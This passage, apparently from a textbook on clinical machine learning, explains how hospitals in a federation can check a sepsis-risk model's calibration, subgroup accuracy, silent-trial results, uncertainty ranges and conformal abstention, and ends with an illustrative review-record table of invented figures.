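where $z$ is the model's score. A well-calibrated model has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If $a$ is below zero while $b$ is 1, every score is too high by the same amount. If $b$ is below 1, the model exaggerates the differences between patients. Suppose again that Hospital C's own lactate weight of 0.2 is right for its patients. Among those with a respiratory rate of 28, $a$ would be −0.66 and $b$ would be 0.4, which tells the committee that subtracting a constant won't correct the model. It doesn't tell the committee why.

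A model can also be accurate on average but wrong for a particular kind of patient. Suppose that 25 of the 100 patients at Hospital C to whom the model gave about a 60% risk of sepsis had chronic kidney disease, and that five of those 25 (20%) had sepsis, compared with 44% of the other 75. With only 25 patients, the true rate for those with kidney disease could be anywhere from about 9% to 39%. Hospital C would need several times as many patients, or matching results from A and B, to know whether the sepsis rate really differs for patients with kidney disease.

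Another weakness of past records is that they are tidier than live ones. In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see its alerts. Staff later compare the alerts with the diagnoses. The trial shows whether test results reach the model in time and in the right units, how many alerts a ward would get, and whether they would come early enough to be useful.

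Suppose the sepsis model produces 200 silent alerts at Hospital C in two months, and 76 of those patients turn out to have sepsis. Doctors had already started antibiotics for 46 of the 76 when the alert came, so only 30 of the 200 alerts could have led to earlier treatment. A committee that knew only that 38% of alerts were correct would have overestimated the benefit.

Hiding the alerts from clinicians also keeps the alerts from affecting the results. Once clinicians see them, they may treat patients early enough to prevent the organ damage that defines sepsis, so that a correct alert looks like a false alarm. But a silent trial can't show whether alerts improve care, because nobody acts on them. Testing that requires a trial in which some wards or patients get the alerts and others don't. Hospitals also need to decide beforehand what researchers should do if they notice a silent alert for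 a patient who is deteriorating untreated.

### Uncertainty and abstention

The clinician might reasonably ask how reliable the model's 60% estimate is. The 60% expresses uncertainty about whether this patient has sepsis, but the estimate is itself uncertain, because it would have been different if the hospitals had trained the model on other patients.

Developers often estimate the second kind by retraining the model many times on random samples of the same records. With 10,000 patients, the results would hardly vary, and the screen might show "58% to 62%". That range would be misleading at Hospital C, because nearly all the sampled records would come from A and B.

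A federation can use the disagreement between its hospitals to calculate a more realistic range. The lactate weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 have a weighted standard deviation of about 0.13. At a lactate of 3.0, this moves the score by about 0.4 in either direction, so the risk runs from 50% to 69%. The server can calculate this from sums alone, as it could for the age curve. The range is still too narrow to include the 38% that Hospital C found, and an error shared by all three hospitals wouldn't widen it.

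Conformal prediction gives a guarantee instead of an estimate. Hospital C takes 99 past patients who weren't used in training and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gave a 60% chance of sepsis to a patient who had it, that patient scores 0.40. The hospital ranks the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th, say 0.65, as a cutoff. For a new patient, the software lists every outcome that would score 0.65 or less. Over many patients, the list will contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time.

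For the patient at 60%, sepsis would score 0.40 and no sepsis 0.60, so the software lists both. It has no firm answer and could abstain (make no recommendation). For a patient at 92%, it lists only sepsis.

The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the 99 used for calibration. If those 99 came from Hospital A, the guarantee would mean little at Hospital C, so each hospital has to calibrate on its own patients. The guarantee also holds only on average, so it can fail for individual patients. For example, the software would list only sepsis for the patient with a lactate of 8.0, whose risk the shared model greatly overestimates.

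Abstention can reduce the number of wrong recommendations, but somebody still has to make the decision. It is dangerous if staff mistake it for reassurance. A nurse who sees no alert may assume that the model found no sign of sepsis, so the screen should show that the model made no assessment. The committee should also check which patients get no assessment. If the model abstains for 5% of patients at Hospital A and 30% at Hospital C, the smaller of the two, then Hospital C has contributed its records to a tool that mostly serves Hospital A.

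### A review record for the sepsis alert

The table assembles these items for the patient at Hospital C. As before, the figures are invented.

| Item and entry | Who supplies it | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: lactate 3.0, respiratory rate 28, with the time of each | Hospital C | Did infection or a seizure raise the lactate? |
| Output: risk 60%, alert above 50% | The software at Hospital C | Does she have sepsis? |
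| Contributions compared with Hospital C's patients: lactate 0.2, respiratory rate 0.5 | The software at Hospital C | Are the model's weights right for her? |
| Change that would cancel the alert: lactate of 2.2 or less | The software at Hospital C | Would she then have been safe without treatment? |
| Local calibration: 38 of the last 100 similar patients had sepsis | Hospital C | Why does the model overestimate? |
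| Silent trial: 30 of 200 alerts could have led to earlier treatment | Hospital C | Would patients have done better? |
| Range across hospitals: 50% to 69% | The server, from sums | Do all the hospitals share an error? |
| Training patients: 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 | Each hospital | Do any also appear in the test data? |
| Lactate measured in 7%, 100% and 100% of them | Each hospital | Why did A's doctors order the test? |
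| Definition of sepsis at each hospital | Each hospital | Did staff apply it correctly? |
| Sensitivity in dialysis patients: 28 of 40 | All three, as a total | How does the model do at Hospital C, where there were only four? |
| Version, release date and hospitals that took part | The server | Which hospital's data caused a change, if secure aggregation hid the updates? |

The clinician should see only a few of these entries. To avoid overload, the FDA's guidance recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making the rest available on request. A short message could give the 60%, the 38 in 100, the two measurements and the lactate level at which the alert would disappear. She could respond to each of these by re-examining the patient or repeating the test.

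The committee would read the whole table before the model went live and again for each new version. The 7% entry would have stopped most committees, but it appears here because an investigation had already found the fault. If the record had listed the measured share for every input, the fault would have been visible without anyone first suspecting lactate. For a model with hundreds of inputs, software could flag those whose share differs widely between hospitals.

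A regulator would want the same record from every hospital and evidence that the entries are true. It might check one hospital's counts against its charts. If a hospital declines to answer, the record should include the refusal and the reason for it, because an empty cell could also mean that nobody asked.
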